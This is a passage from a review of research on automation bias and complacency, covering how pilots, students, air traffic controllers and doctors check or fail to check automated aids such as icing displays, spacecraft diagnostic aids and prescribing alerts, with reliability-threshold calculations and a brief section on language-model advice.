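This pattern makes sense because a pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail still has to work out a response, and in doing so may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as the display suggests. A pilot who reads an instruction can carry it out without that step. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Their conclusion applies to the choice between displays, while the decision to have an aid at all depends on how often it is right.

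### How reliable the icing aid would have to be

The three stall rates are enough to estimate the reliability at which the aid starts to reduce stalls, using the formula for an aid's overall effect. If r is the share of approaches on which the aid is right, the aid helps when

**18.08r + 88.89(1 − r) < 30.00**

Multiplying out the bracket and collecting the terms in r gives

**88.89 − 70.81r < 30.00**

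**58.89 < 70.81r**

**r > 0.832**

Accurate information from the aid prevents about 12 stalls in every 100 approaches, while inaccurate information adds about 59. It takes about five correct outputs to offset each wrong one, so the aid must be right on more than about 83% of approaches to reduce stalls overall.

| Reliability of the aid | Expected stalls per 100 approaches with icing |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30.0 |
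| 70% | 39.3 |
| 80% | 32.2 |
| 90% | 25.2 |
| 99% | 18.8 |

An aid that is right four times out of five sounds useful, but on these figures it would cause more stalls than it prevented.

The threshold is approximate, partly because only nine pilots flew without an aid. If each had stalled on one fewer of the 20 approaches, the unaided stall rate would have been 25% and the threshold 90%. Accurate information helped only modestly, so a small change in the unaided rate makes a large difference to the benefit.

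The calculation also assumes that pilots would not follow the aid's mistakes more readily as it became more reliable. But even if every inaccurate output led to a stall, the threshold would rise only to about 85%.

Another assumption, that the cases in which the aid fails are no harder than the rest, could matter more. Sarter and Schroeder could choose when to make the aid wrong, but a real system might fail mainly in unusual conditions that are also hard for unaided pilots. Suppose that pilots without the aid would stall on 60% of the approaches where it fails and on 30% of the others. Wrong information would then add about 29 stalls per 100 of those approaches instead of 59, and the threshold would fall to about 71%. If the aid instead failed in cases that pilots usually handle well, the threshold would be higher than 83%.

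Finally, the reliability threshold may differ between the two displays. If accurate status and command displays prevented the same number of stalls, the command display would have to be more reliable to be worth having, because its mistakes do more harm.

The same reasoning applied to Skitka's students gives a similar threshold of about 80%. Her aid was right on 88% of events, which is why the students who had it did better overall. The two thresholds are probably similar by coincidence, because the tasks were so different, and neither is a general standard for automation. An aid that helped a great deal when right and did little harm when wrong could be worth having even if it were much less reliable.

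### From the simulator to the cockpit

Experimenters plant faults far more often than airline equipment produces them, because they need enough errors to measure. The students in Skitka's experiment met 12 faults in about 67 minutes, which gave them far more reason to keep checking than the Royal Majesty's officers had with their GPS. Experiments of this kind may therefore understate how much people rely on automation that almost never fails.

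Other features of simulators could exaggerate the problem. Mistakes in a simulator don't endanger anyone, and students taking part for course credit have little reason to stay alert for an hour. Because airlines use simulators to practise emergencies, pilots may find an engine-fire message more believable there than on an ordinary flight, and shut down the engine more readily.

These influences work in opposite directions, and no one knows their relative size, so the percentages are poor estimates of how often airline pilots make such errors in service. The differences between groups are more trustworthy because both groups faced the same artificial conditions. Skitka's comparison of 59% with 97% is therefore stronger evidence that an aid changes behaviour than the 1998 study's more dramatic finding that every pilot shut down the engine.

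Mosier describes a 2007 study in which she and her colleagues gave pilots problems to diagnose, sometimes with indicators that contradicted one another. When the indicators conflicted, the pilots took longer, consulted more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure, however, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses, and these effects were worse when the indicators conflicted.

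In a 2004 analysis of pilots' incident reports, Mosier and a colleague found that pilots often described cross-checking their indicators when equipment failed. These are pilots' own accounts, which phantom memory may make unreliable. But together with the 2007 experiment, they suggest that pilots know how to check and often do so when they have time. An engine fire leaves them very little time, so the false warning in the 1998 study tested their checking when they were least likely to do it.

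## Monitoring experiments and the attentional account

The pilots in Mosier's later research searched less thoroughly when they were rushed. Other experiments, on people who supervise automated equipment, suggest a reason. People with several tasks give most of their attention to the ones they must do themselves, which leaves less for the automated ones.

### The three-task experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people who were not pilots three computer tasks modelled on a pilot's work. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, switched pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level, and watched a set of engine gauges. Automation detected and corrected malfunctions on the gauges, but sometimes it missed one, and the participant had to notice and respond.

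For some participants, the automation caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either 14 or 9 in every 16. For the others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those whose automation varied detected 82%. In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not the automation's reliability varied.

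The second experiment shows that the failures were easy to see. People missed most of them only when they had other work and the automation's reliability was constant. Workload alone can't explain the gap between detection rates of 33% and 82%, because both groups had the same three tasks. The constant automation wasn't always reliable enough to justify their confidence either, since one version missed seven of every 16 malfunctions. People can get used to a steady failure rate, whereas a change in reliability may remind them to watch the gauges.

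This result helps explain why an earlier study found little complacency. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people watch simulated air traffic for two hours, some with an aid that warned when two aircraft were going to come too close. The aid failed once early in the session and once late. People with the aid were slower to respond to the first failure, but overall they monitored as well as people without it. Participants had no other task competing for their attention. With only two failures per person, the study could also easily have missed a modest effect.

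The automation in the three-task experiment failed far more often than equipment in service does, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) used the same tasks with a single failure in a 30-minute session. Most people who had only the gauges to watch detected it, but only about half of those doing all three tasks did. Fewer people in the three-task group noticed the failure when it occurred in the last ten minutes than when it occurred in the first ten.

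Researchers later found complacency in experienced pilots and air traffic controllers too. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that both novices and experts are susceptible to complacency when manual tasks compete with an automated one, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Where people look

Someone who misses a failed gauge may never have looked at it, or may have looked without noticing anything wrong. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) recorded the eye movements of professional air traffic controllers who had an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers were more likely to miss it than when they worked without the aid. Those who missed it had looked at the radar fewer times than those who caught it.

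This is the most direct evidence that people with an aid miss problems because they look less. However, the association may partly reflect the effect of suspicion on looking, since a controller who suspects a conflict has a reason to keep looking at the radar.

People can look in the right place and still miss a problem. Duley and colleagues (1997) moved the engine gauges to the middle of the joystick task, where participants had to keep their eyes anyway, but participants still missed failures. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked pilots' eyes in a simulator and found that some looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but were still wrong about which mode it was in. So Asiana's pilots could have looked at the word HOLD without registering it, though nobody recorded where they were looking.

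### Counting what people check

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology measured checking directly using AutoCAMS, a simulation in which a student supervises a spacecraft's life-support system. The system normally keeps conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits by itself. When a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm and names the cause. The student then decides whether to order the repair that fits this diagnosis.

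Tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent changes are hidden until the student clicks on them, and each stays visible for ten seconds, so the computer records every reading the student opens. The researchers worked out in advance which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis, and measured verification by the share of those readings that a student opened. The students were engineering undergraduates with several hours of training, and the experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong and that they should check it.

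### Warned trainees and trainees who had experienced failures

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether it is enough to warn people that an aid might fail. They gave this warning to all 24 students they trained, one of whom they later excluded for not following the procedure. Half of the students trained with an aid that raised no alarm for two of ten faults, and the other half with an aid that worked perfectly.

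In the test that followed, the students dealt with 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid handled most of them correctly, but it raised no alarm for the 10th or 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Warned only | Warned, and had experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

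These percentages are based on very few people. They are consistent with 8 of 10 students versus 2 of 11 for the first missed alarm, and 2 of 9 versus 2 of 11 for the second. Even so, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the first.

The difference between the two groups had almost disappeared by the second missed alarm. The warned students had apparently learned more from one failure during the test than from the warning. Researchers call the higher risk at the first failure the first-failure effect. Averaging over many failures can therefore make people look safer than they are, because an operator whose equipment fails once in ten years meets each failure as if it were the first.

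The students had learned not to rely on the aid to raise an alarm, but they continued to rely on its diagnoses. When it gave its wrong diagnosis, 74% of them (17 of 23) followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. By then the aid had failed to raise an alarm twice in the test, and twice more in training for half of the students. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more carefully, but were no more watchful when there was no alarm.

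Bahner and colleagues inferred that trainees need to experience failures of each main function of an aid. Their results support this for alarms and diagnoses, which the students could easily tell apart, but don't establish whether people also draw separate lessons about functions that are harder to distinguish.

### Three routes to a commission error

With AutoCAMS, researchers could distinguish people who made an error because they never checked the contradictory information from those who checked it and followed the aid anyway. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, about 80% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the relevant readings. The other 20% had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

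Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, examined this second group more closely in two experiments. In the first, 42 students worked with an aid and 14 without. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 aided students (43%) ordered the wrong repair, while 13 of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly. The aid therefore accounts for most of these errors. But when its diagnoses were correct, the students using it made almost no mistakes, whereas the unaided students got about 9% of comparable faults wrong.

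Eleven of the 18 had opened every necessary reading. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

That suggested they had looked at the readings without taking them in, but a student who noticed the contradiction and quickly dismissed it might have left the same record. So in the second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, had already reported this experiment in 2010, so the two publications are a single piece of evidence.)

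Eleven of the 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. One accurately reported the contradictory readings but could not give a clear reason for following the aid anyway.

| | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Did not check fully | Checked fully, but did not take it in | Checked fully and discounted it |
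|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 in these two columns together | |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

People can therefore commit this error by not checking, by looking without taking in what they see, or by discounting evidence they have understood. The evidence for looking without taking in is suggestive, but the direct test of it rests on four students. One reason to take them seriously is that, of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

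Three of the four students who were wrong said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied. It was actually much lower. This resembles the phantom memories of the pilots in the fire-warning experiment, but here the computer's record shows that the students had opened the reading shortly before they described it.

Manzey and colleagues attribute these errors to inattention. They think confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting what one already believes, is unlikely, because the students were well trained and the readings were unambiguous. A sceptic might reply that this dismisses confirmation bias too quickly. A student who had taken in nothing could have said so, but three of the four named the value they had reason to expect. They may have misread the gauge because the diagnosis influenced them, or worked out a plausible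 answer when asked.

The same experiments bear on how much an aid should do. Students in the first experiment used one of three versions of the AutoCAMS aid. The simplest only gave a diagnosis, the next also listed the actions to take, and the most automated carried out those actions once the student approved. Six, seven and five students respectively, out of 14 in each group, followed the wrong diagnosis. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing study, by contrast, wrong information did more damage when the display gave pilots a command. Groups of 14 are too small to exclude a moderate difference between the versions. A simpler explanation for the similar results is that all three versions presented the diagnosis in the same way, and the error was accepting it.

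The most automated aid made students check less thoroughly. For the hardest faults, students had to read the gauges and also adjust the system to see how it responded. Students with the most automated aid usually opened the gauges but tended to skip the adjustments.

### The integrated attentional model

By around 2000, researchers knew a good deal about when complacency occurs and how to reduce it, for instance by periodically returning control to the operator. But these findings lacked a strong psychological theory, according to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which proposed a computer model of complacency. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey offered a broader account. They argued that complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately, are overlapping results of how people allocate attention.

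Their model begins with complacency potential, a person's tendency to monitor a particular system less attentively. This tendency depends on the person, including their general attitudes to technology, and on the system, including its reliability and consistency. Whether it affects behaviour depends on the situation. Someone with nothing else to do may monitor a trusted system well enough, as the single-task experiments suggest. The same person may check it less often or less carefully when tired or busy with other work, and this attentional bias is at the centre of the model.

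The person then loses situation awareness, meaning they no longer have an accurate picture of what the system is doing. This has no visible consequences while the automation works. When it fails, the person may miss the problem (an omission error) or accept a wrong recommendation (a commission error).

Two feedback loops change complacency potential over time. In the positive loop, the automation works, so skipping checks does no harm and the person feels justified in checking even less. Some psychologists call this learned carelessness. In the negative loop, the person sees the automation fail, trusts it less and starts checking again.

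The Royal Majesty's second officer illustrates this model well. Every uneventful watch gave him another reason not to consult the Loran-C receiver, and his mistaken belief about the ship's position did no visible harm until the ship ran aground. But it is easy to fit a model to one accident afterwards, so experiments are a better test. They support some parts of this model more than others.

The evidence for the negative loop is good. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session. All the students received a wrong diagnosis at the end, and only two of these 44 followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. The students who had an early failure followed by four half-hour blocks also checked more, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings compared with 92.0% for those who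 had not seen the aid fail. These results do not fit well with the claim by Parasuraman and Manzey that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Instructions alone did little for these students, but practical experience of the right kind of failure apparently helped.

The positive loop has less support. If good experience makes people careless, students should make more errors after a long run of correct diagnoses than after a short one. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 after 20 correct ones. The difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Trust rose as the aid kept working, but the share of necessary readings that students opened did not fall significantly. A session of about two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop,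 since it is supposed to take months or years in a real job.

Complacency potential is also hard to characterize as a trait. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues grouped 40 students by high or low complacency potential. Some worked with a system that switched a tracking task between automatic and manual control according to their brain activity. Students with high complacency potential had better situation awareness with this system, but it made no significant difference to performance. This finding may help in choosing equipment, but it doesn't establish that the trait predicts who will miss a failure.

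A newer questionnaire treats the trait as at least two attitudes. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* tested ten new items on 475 people online and found that the items formed two scales, one of which concerned using automation to relieve workload. Such a survey can show that people answer related questions consistently. To show that the answers predict behaviour, researchers would have to give people the questionnaire first and then see who fails to notice a fault. Parasuraman and Riley warned in 1997 that individual differences make it hard to predict how people will use automation.

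The model also deliberately excludes commission errors in which a person understands the contradictory evidence but follows the aid anyway. Inattention can't explain these errors. Only one student in the AutoCAMS experiments clearly made this kind of error, which may be because the students were trained and had clear rules for interpreting each reading. A doctor looking at an ambiguous scan has much more room to decide that the computer is probably right.

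### When it is rational not to check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. If a gauge goes wrong once a month and an operator has ten other things to watch, checking it every few seconds would waste attention. A sensible operator checks it occasionally and will sometimes miss a brief failure between checks. Moray and Inagaki argued that before calling operators complacent, researchers must work out how often the operators ought to check and show that they check less often than that.

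In the three-task experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues measured how many failures people detected, which is weak evidence of whether they divided their attention badly. The joystick needed constant correction, while the gauges rarely needed any action, so participants who concentrated on the joystick may have been doing the three tasks as well as one person could.

AutoCAMS was partly an answer to this objection. Its designers specified the readings needed to verify each diagnosis and counted how many a student opened, so they could identify incomplete checking even when the aid was right and no error followed. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, this measure also predicted errors. Students who later followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 89% for those who rejected it.

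But the standard was complete verification of every diagnosis. It defines what a thorough check involves without establishing that a thorough check is worth making. For that, one has to compare the cost of checking with the expected benefit. Checking pays when

**p × d × L > c**

where p is the probability that the aid is wrong, d is the probability that a check will reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on the error, and c is the cost of the check.

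The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues gives rough values for some of these. The aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses, so p is about 0.053. A wrong repair order wasted about 60 seconds, the time a repair took. If a full check was certain to reveal the error, d is 1, and the expected saving is

**0.053 × 1 × 60 seconds ≈ 3.2 seconds**

Considering time alone, a check was worthwhile only if it took less than about three seconds. Even the easiest check required students to find, open and interpret two readings, which would probably take longer. A student who wanted to finish quickly could reasonably have accepted every diagnosis without checking it.

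Saving time was not the students' only goal, though, because oxygen could drift outside safe limits during a wrong repair. In a real spacecraft, the crew's lives would depend on that oxygen. If a wrong repair were as bad as losing ten minutes, a check of up to about 32 seconds would be worthwhile. The experimenters had also told the students to check each diagnosis. Those who didn't were neglecting their instructions, but whether they were using their attention badly depends on how bad a wrong repair was (L), which nobody had specified.

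Other details suggest the students were economising sensibly. As the first experiment went on, they opened fewer of the readings that were helpful but not essential, while still opening about 93.5% of those they needed for a conclusive check. They also checked slightly less when checking took more work, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough and 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system. Bahner and colleagues, whose students opened only about 60% of the listed readings, had counted all relevant readings, so some of what they called complacency may have been efficient checking.

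The rational defence works less well for students who opened the right readings but didn't take them in. They had already spent most of the effort, so c was nearly as high as for a proper check, while d was close to zero. Someone deliberately saving effort would have skipped the clicks as well. More likely, checking had become a routine they carried out because the instructions required it.

### Trust and checking

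Researchers often ask people how much they trust an automated system because this is much easier than recording what they check, but the answers are a poor substitute. According to slides from a 2021 event at the National Academies in Washington, trust (an attitude) has a positive but often low correlation with dependence (a behaviour).

Trust and checking can change separately, as they did among students who met an early wrong diagnosis in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues. Their trust fell sharply and then gradually recovered, with roughly 20 correct diagnoses needed to make up for one failure, but they checked almost everything throughout. A manager who surveyed them near the end would have seen their trust returning and might have worried about complacency despite their continued checking.

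People who say they distrust a system may still stop checking it when they are busy. This is probably more dangerous than saying they trust it but continuing to check. The attentional account predicts such lapses, since other tasks can draw attention away from a system whatever a person thinks of it.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

The order of events makes it hard to tell from the AutoCAMS results whether wrong advice is more harmful than no advice. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the wrong diagnosis always came after two missed alarms, when students already had reason to be suspicious.

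Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared two kinds of first failure in an automated aid. Participants ran a process-control simulation with an aid that worked perfectly several times, then gave one group wrong advice and another group none. Both failures made performance worse. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which mainly slowed people down.

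This makes sense if people notice that the advice is missing, because they then know they have to work out the answer themselves. Wrong advice gives them an answer and a reason to stop looking. When an alarm is missing, nothing alerts the person to the problem. In the AutoCAMS experiment, 80% of the students who had only been warned about failures missed the first fault that came without an alarm.

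## Prescribing experiments with wrong or missing alerts

According to the attentional account, people neglect an automated aid mainly when other work competes for their attention. The largest electronic prescribing experiment described here is a useful test of that idea because its participants had only one task, no time limit and a drug reference they could open with one click.

### How prescribing alerts work

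A doctor who prescribes electronically enters a drug and a dose for a patient. The software compares the order with a set of rules and shows an alert if the order breaks one. According to *The impact of patient information on prescribing errors*, some rules concern only the order, such as a maximum dose. Others compare the order with the patient's other drugs, allergies, kidney function or pregnancy. Some alerts have little to do with safety. Physicians surveyed for *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* considered an alert about the pharmacy's daily deadline the most problematic.

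An alert usually describes the problem and lets the doctor cancel the order or override the warning. If a rule is missing or the patient's record is incomplete, a dangerous order may produce no alert, which can lead to an omission error. If a rule is too broad or the record is out of date, the software may warn against a safe drug, which can lead to a commission error.

Suppose a man who takes simvastatin for his cholesterol comes into hospital with pneumonia. His doctor has three drugs to order: simvastatin, the antibiotic clarithromycin, and paracetamol. Clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, which can then build up and cause severe muscle damage, so patients should not take the two together. The prescribing software has no rule for this pair, but a faulty rule produces a warning about the paracetamol. The doctor cancels the paracetamol and orders the other two.

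If she had looked up paracetamol, she would have found no reason to withhold it, but she would still have ordered the dangerous pair. To catch that error, she had to remember the interaction or look up clarithromycin or simvastatin without an on-screen prompt. A pharmacist could also have caught it, but not by relying on the same alerts.

### Medical students with faulty alerts

Lyell and colleagues tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student worked through nine written scenarios, each with a short patient history and a list of three or eight drugs to order. One drug on each list was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of these nine prescribing errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

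Each student had working alerts in three scenarios, faulty alerts in three and no alerts in three. In each faulty scenario, the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always double-check them against the drug reference.

| Scenario | Missed the dangerous order: no alerts | Working alerts | Faulty alerts | Withheld the safe drug: no alerts | Faulty alerts |
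|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three drugs | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Three drugs, with an interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Eight drugs | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Working alerts helped the students a lot, partly because they did so badly without any. If both kinds of error count equally and the earlier assumptions hold, the software would have to work properly in about 67% of scenarios to break even, compared with 80% or more for the icing aid and for Skitka's students.

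Lyell and colleagues also reported that working alerts decreased prescribing errors by 58.8% and faulty ones increased them by 86.6%. These percentages are changes in the total number of errors, from 320 without alerts to 132 with working alerts and 597 with faulty ones. *ChatGPT in Medical Education* incorrectly presents them as error rates, which would mean that students with working alerts still went wrong more than half the time. The 86.6% is also somewhat inflated, because the analysis included 356 scenarios with faulty alerts and 324 without alerts. Per scenario, the increase was about 70%.

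Neither the interruptions nor the longer drug lists made automation bias worse. This is only weak evidence against the attentional account. Students without alerts missed about as many dangerous orders on the long lists as on the short ones, so the long lists may not have been much harder. After an interruption, half-finished orders were still on the screen and could remind students where they had stopped.

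A bigger problem for the account is that students showed automation bias even when they had nothing else to do. In the three-task experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who had only gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures. But a failed gauge is easy to recognise, whereas a dangerous prescription looks like any other unless the reader knows the drug or looks it up. How hard the advice is to check may therefore matter as much as competing work, a possibility that later reviews examine.

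### What the students looked up

The computer also recorded which drug reference entries each student opened. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analysed these records in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, leaving out the interrupted scenarios.

| Per 100 scenarios | No alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up the dangerous drug and caught the error | 30 | 8 |
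| Looked it up but missed the error | 17 | 7 |
| Did not look it up but caught the error anyway | 23 | 15 |
| Did not look it up and missed the error | 30 | 70 |

Students looked up the dangerous drug in 47% of scenarios without alerts but only 15% of those with faulty alerts. This is close to automation bias as Mosier and Skitka defined it.

Yet reduced checking explains only part of the harm. If students with faulty alerts had looked up the dangerous drug as often as they did without alerts, and had benefited as much as those who did look it up, they would still have missed the error in about 65% of scenarios. They actually missed it in 77% with faulty alerts and 47% without alerts. More checking would therefore have prevented about 12 of the 30 extra misses per 100 scenarios.

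Much of the rest comes from scenarios in which students did not look up the dangerous drug. They caught 43% of these errors without alerts, but only 17% when the alerts were faulty. Perhaps they thought less carefully about each order when they believed the software was checking it. But the comparison is imperfect, because the students who skipped the reference when they had no alerts may have been the ones who knew the drugs best.

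The alerts also changed what students checked. With faulty alerts, they looked up the wrongly flagged drug in 49% of scenarios, about three times as often as the dangerous drug that had no alert. Like the doctor with the paracetamol, many of them checked the software's warning but not the orders it hadn't flagged. Requiring doctors to verify every alert would strengthen this habit and wouldn't help them catch errors that trigger no alert.

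Students who looked up the drug flagged by a false alert still followed the alert and withheld the drug 46% of the time, compared with 83% for those who did not look it up. Lyell and colleagues compare this with the "looking but not seeing" of the AutoCAMS students. But dismissing a false alert is harder than comparing a gauge with its normal range, because the student has to read an entry and be confident that it contains no relevant warning. The study recorded whether students opened an entry, but not whether they read the right paragraph.

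The researchers think it very likely that reduced checking caused errors. The difference between students who looked up a drug and those who did not probably exaggerates the effect, since suspicion can prompt checking, as it may have done among the air traffic controllers. In the scenarios without alerts, students were also told that the alerts were off and that they should use the drug reference to find errors, which may account for some of their extra checking.

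In another analysis of the same data, published in 2018, Lyell and colleagues tested whether students made these errors because they were mentally overloaded. Students who made omission errors, missing a dangerous order, had experienced less cognitive load than those who caught it. There was no such difference for commission errors. The omission finding fits the idea that people save effort by relying on software, but the higher load could also be a result of catching the error, because noticing a problem gives a person more to think about.

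### General practitioners who answered first

*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard's 2012 doctoral thesis, reports an experiment with 26 British general practitioners (GPs), which she published with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt in 2014. For each of 20 short cases presented online, the GPs wrote a prescription, saw advice from simulated software and could then change the prescription. The advice was right in 14 cases and wrong in six.

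In one case, a 23-year-old man had an infected, swollen elbow and a mild fever. The right prescription was the antibiotic flucloxacillin with a painkiller. Ibuprofen was a wrong prescription because it might ease the pain but would leave the infection untreated.

| | Right after advice | Wrong after advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before advice** | 235 | 27 |
| **Wrong before advice** | 68 | 190 |

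The share of right answers rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. GPs changed a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1% of the 520 cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2%. Goddard used the 5.2% as her measure of automation bias.

That figure understates how easily the GPs were misled. Only 156 cases came with wrong advice, and in about half of those the GP's first answer was probably wrong too. If all 27 harmful changes followed wrong advice, as Goddard assumed in the calculations, the GPs abandoned roughly a third of their right answers when the advice was wrong. By the same reasoning, they corrected a little over a third of their wrong answers when the advice was right. They accepted bad advice almost as readily as good advice, so the software helped them mainly because it was right more often than wrong.

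Goddard's scoring may have exaggerated the changes in both directions. The GPs answered in free text, and some left out the dose. Goddard marked the first answer wrong if the GP added the right dose after seeing the advice, and right if the GP added a wrong dose that the software had advised. This is a reasonable way to record the direction of a change, but the first score sometimes depended on the second answer.

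GPs with more years of clinical experience changed fewer answers, and GPs were less confident in the answers they changed than in those they kept. GPs who trusted this software changed more answers, though they reported their trust only after using it. General trust in decision aids and frequency of use made no significant difference. Goddard also lists case difficulty as an influence in her abstract, but in her results its effect on switching fell just short of statistical significance.

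These factors predict any change of answer, and changes were often improvements. For harmful changes, the differences by experience and by trust in the software were not statistically significant, but 27 such changes are too few to rule out a real effect. Of the four GPs who called the software unreliable, two still changed a right answer to a wrong one.

### Why the two sets of rates are not comparable

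False alerts increased the students' commission errors by about 57 percentage points, while Goddard's headline figure for GPs is 5.2%. Goddard's percentage is a share of all cases, including the 70% with correct advice, whereas Lyell and colleagues counted errors only in scenarios with a false alert. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that experience makes doctors ten times harder to mislead.

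The gap between the students and the GPs narrows if we use the estimate that GPs gave up a third of their right answers, but the tasks still differed too much to attribute the rest of the gap to experience. The GPs had to answer before they saw the advice, while the students saw alerts as they entered their orders. Students who followed a false alert left out a drug, which may feel like the cautious choice, whereas GPs who followed wrong advice had to prescribe something different. On the other hand, the students could use a drug reference to refute a false alert, while Goddard's simulator gave GPs only the advice.

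Goddard's design also can't reveal the kind of omission errors Lyell and colleagues found, because the software offered advice in every case. To compare students with GPs fairly, a researcher would have to give both groups the same cases and software.

### From written scenarios to hospital wards

The students' error rates are far higher than anyone should expect from prescribing software in a hospital. Every scenario contained a dangerous order, and the researchers made the software fail often. Only seven of the 120 students reported any training in electronic prescribing, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as fair. An experienced doctor would recognise more of the errors, and a pharmacist or nurse might catch some of the rest. But hospital doctors are also busier than the students were, and they see a greater variety of alerts. (How often they override alerts is a separate question,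 which hospital records can answer better.)

Goddard's participants were practising doctors, but they were an unusual group. A mailing company sent her invitation to 3,005 GPs, but only 23 clicked through to the study, and she recruited others through contacts. Volunteers like these may be more interested in decision software than most GPs, and nobody knows whether that makes them more or less likely to follow its advice.

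The scenarios also leave out effects of prescribing software that don't involve alerts. *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*, a 2012 study of hospital wards, found that introducing the software almost eliminated unclear and incomplete orders. *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* discusses a possible source of error that also involves no alert, which is accepting an inappropriate dose that the software has filled in by default.

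### Advice from language models

Recent research gives some reason to worry about language models, but no new estimate for prescribing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (October 2026) considers it plausible that fluent, assured wording makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised study in which physicians using a language model showed automation bias, but their task was diagnosis.

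Goddard's much older study contains a hint that wording matters. One person who tried out her experiment felt "quite strongly influenced" by how detailed the advice was, "irrespective of the content". When she asked the GPs what they wanted from decision software, the most common answer was a rationale for the advice. Language models readily supply one, which could help a doctor who checks it but might make the advice more convincing to one who does not. For example, if the software advised ibuprofen for the man's elbow because there was no sign of infection, a doctor who checked would see that his fever and test results contradicted this.

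## Diagnosis experiments with wrong computer advice

Doctors can check a drug alert by looking up the drug, but to check a computer's diagnosis they often have only the same scan or case history to look at again, so they must make the diagnosis themselves. Experiments since the 1990s have measured how often doctors abandon a right answer for a computer's wrong one. The reported rates range from under 1% to over a third, mostly because researchers use different denominators.

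### Diagnostic programs, online searches and heart tracings

Friedman and colleagues (1999) gave 216 medical students, trainees and senior physicians written accounts of difficult cases. They listed possible diagnoses, consulted one of two diagnostic programs and then revised their lists. Participants dropped their own correct diagnosis in favor of wrong advice in 6% of cases, and gained a correct diagnosis after the consultation in about twice as many.

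Two later studies used online searches. Westbrook and colleagues (2005) had 75 doctors and nurses answer clinical questions before and after searching a set of medical databases. McKibbon and Fridsma (2006) ran a smaller study of 23 primary care doctors, who searched whatever sources they normally used.

| | Right at first | Right changed to wrong | Wrong changed to right | Share of right answers lost |
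|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | 39.5% | 6% | 12% | 15% |
| Westbrook and colleagues | 29% | 7% | 28% | 24% |
| McKibbon and Fridsma | 39% | 11% | 14% | 28% |

The last column, which is the third divided by the second, is more telling because someone who starts with a wrong answer has no right answer to lose. But neither search study had a control group that reconsidered its answers without searching. Search engines also return documents rather than advice, so a doctor who ends up wrong may have misread a sound article.

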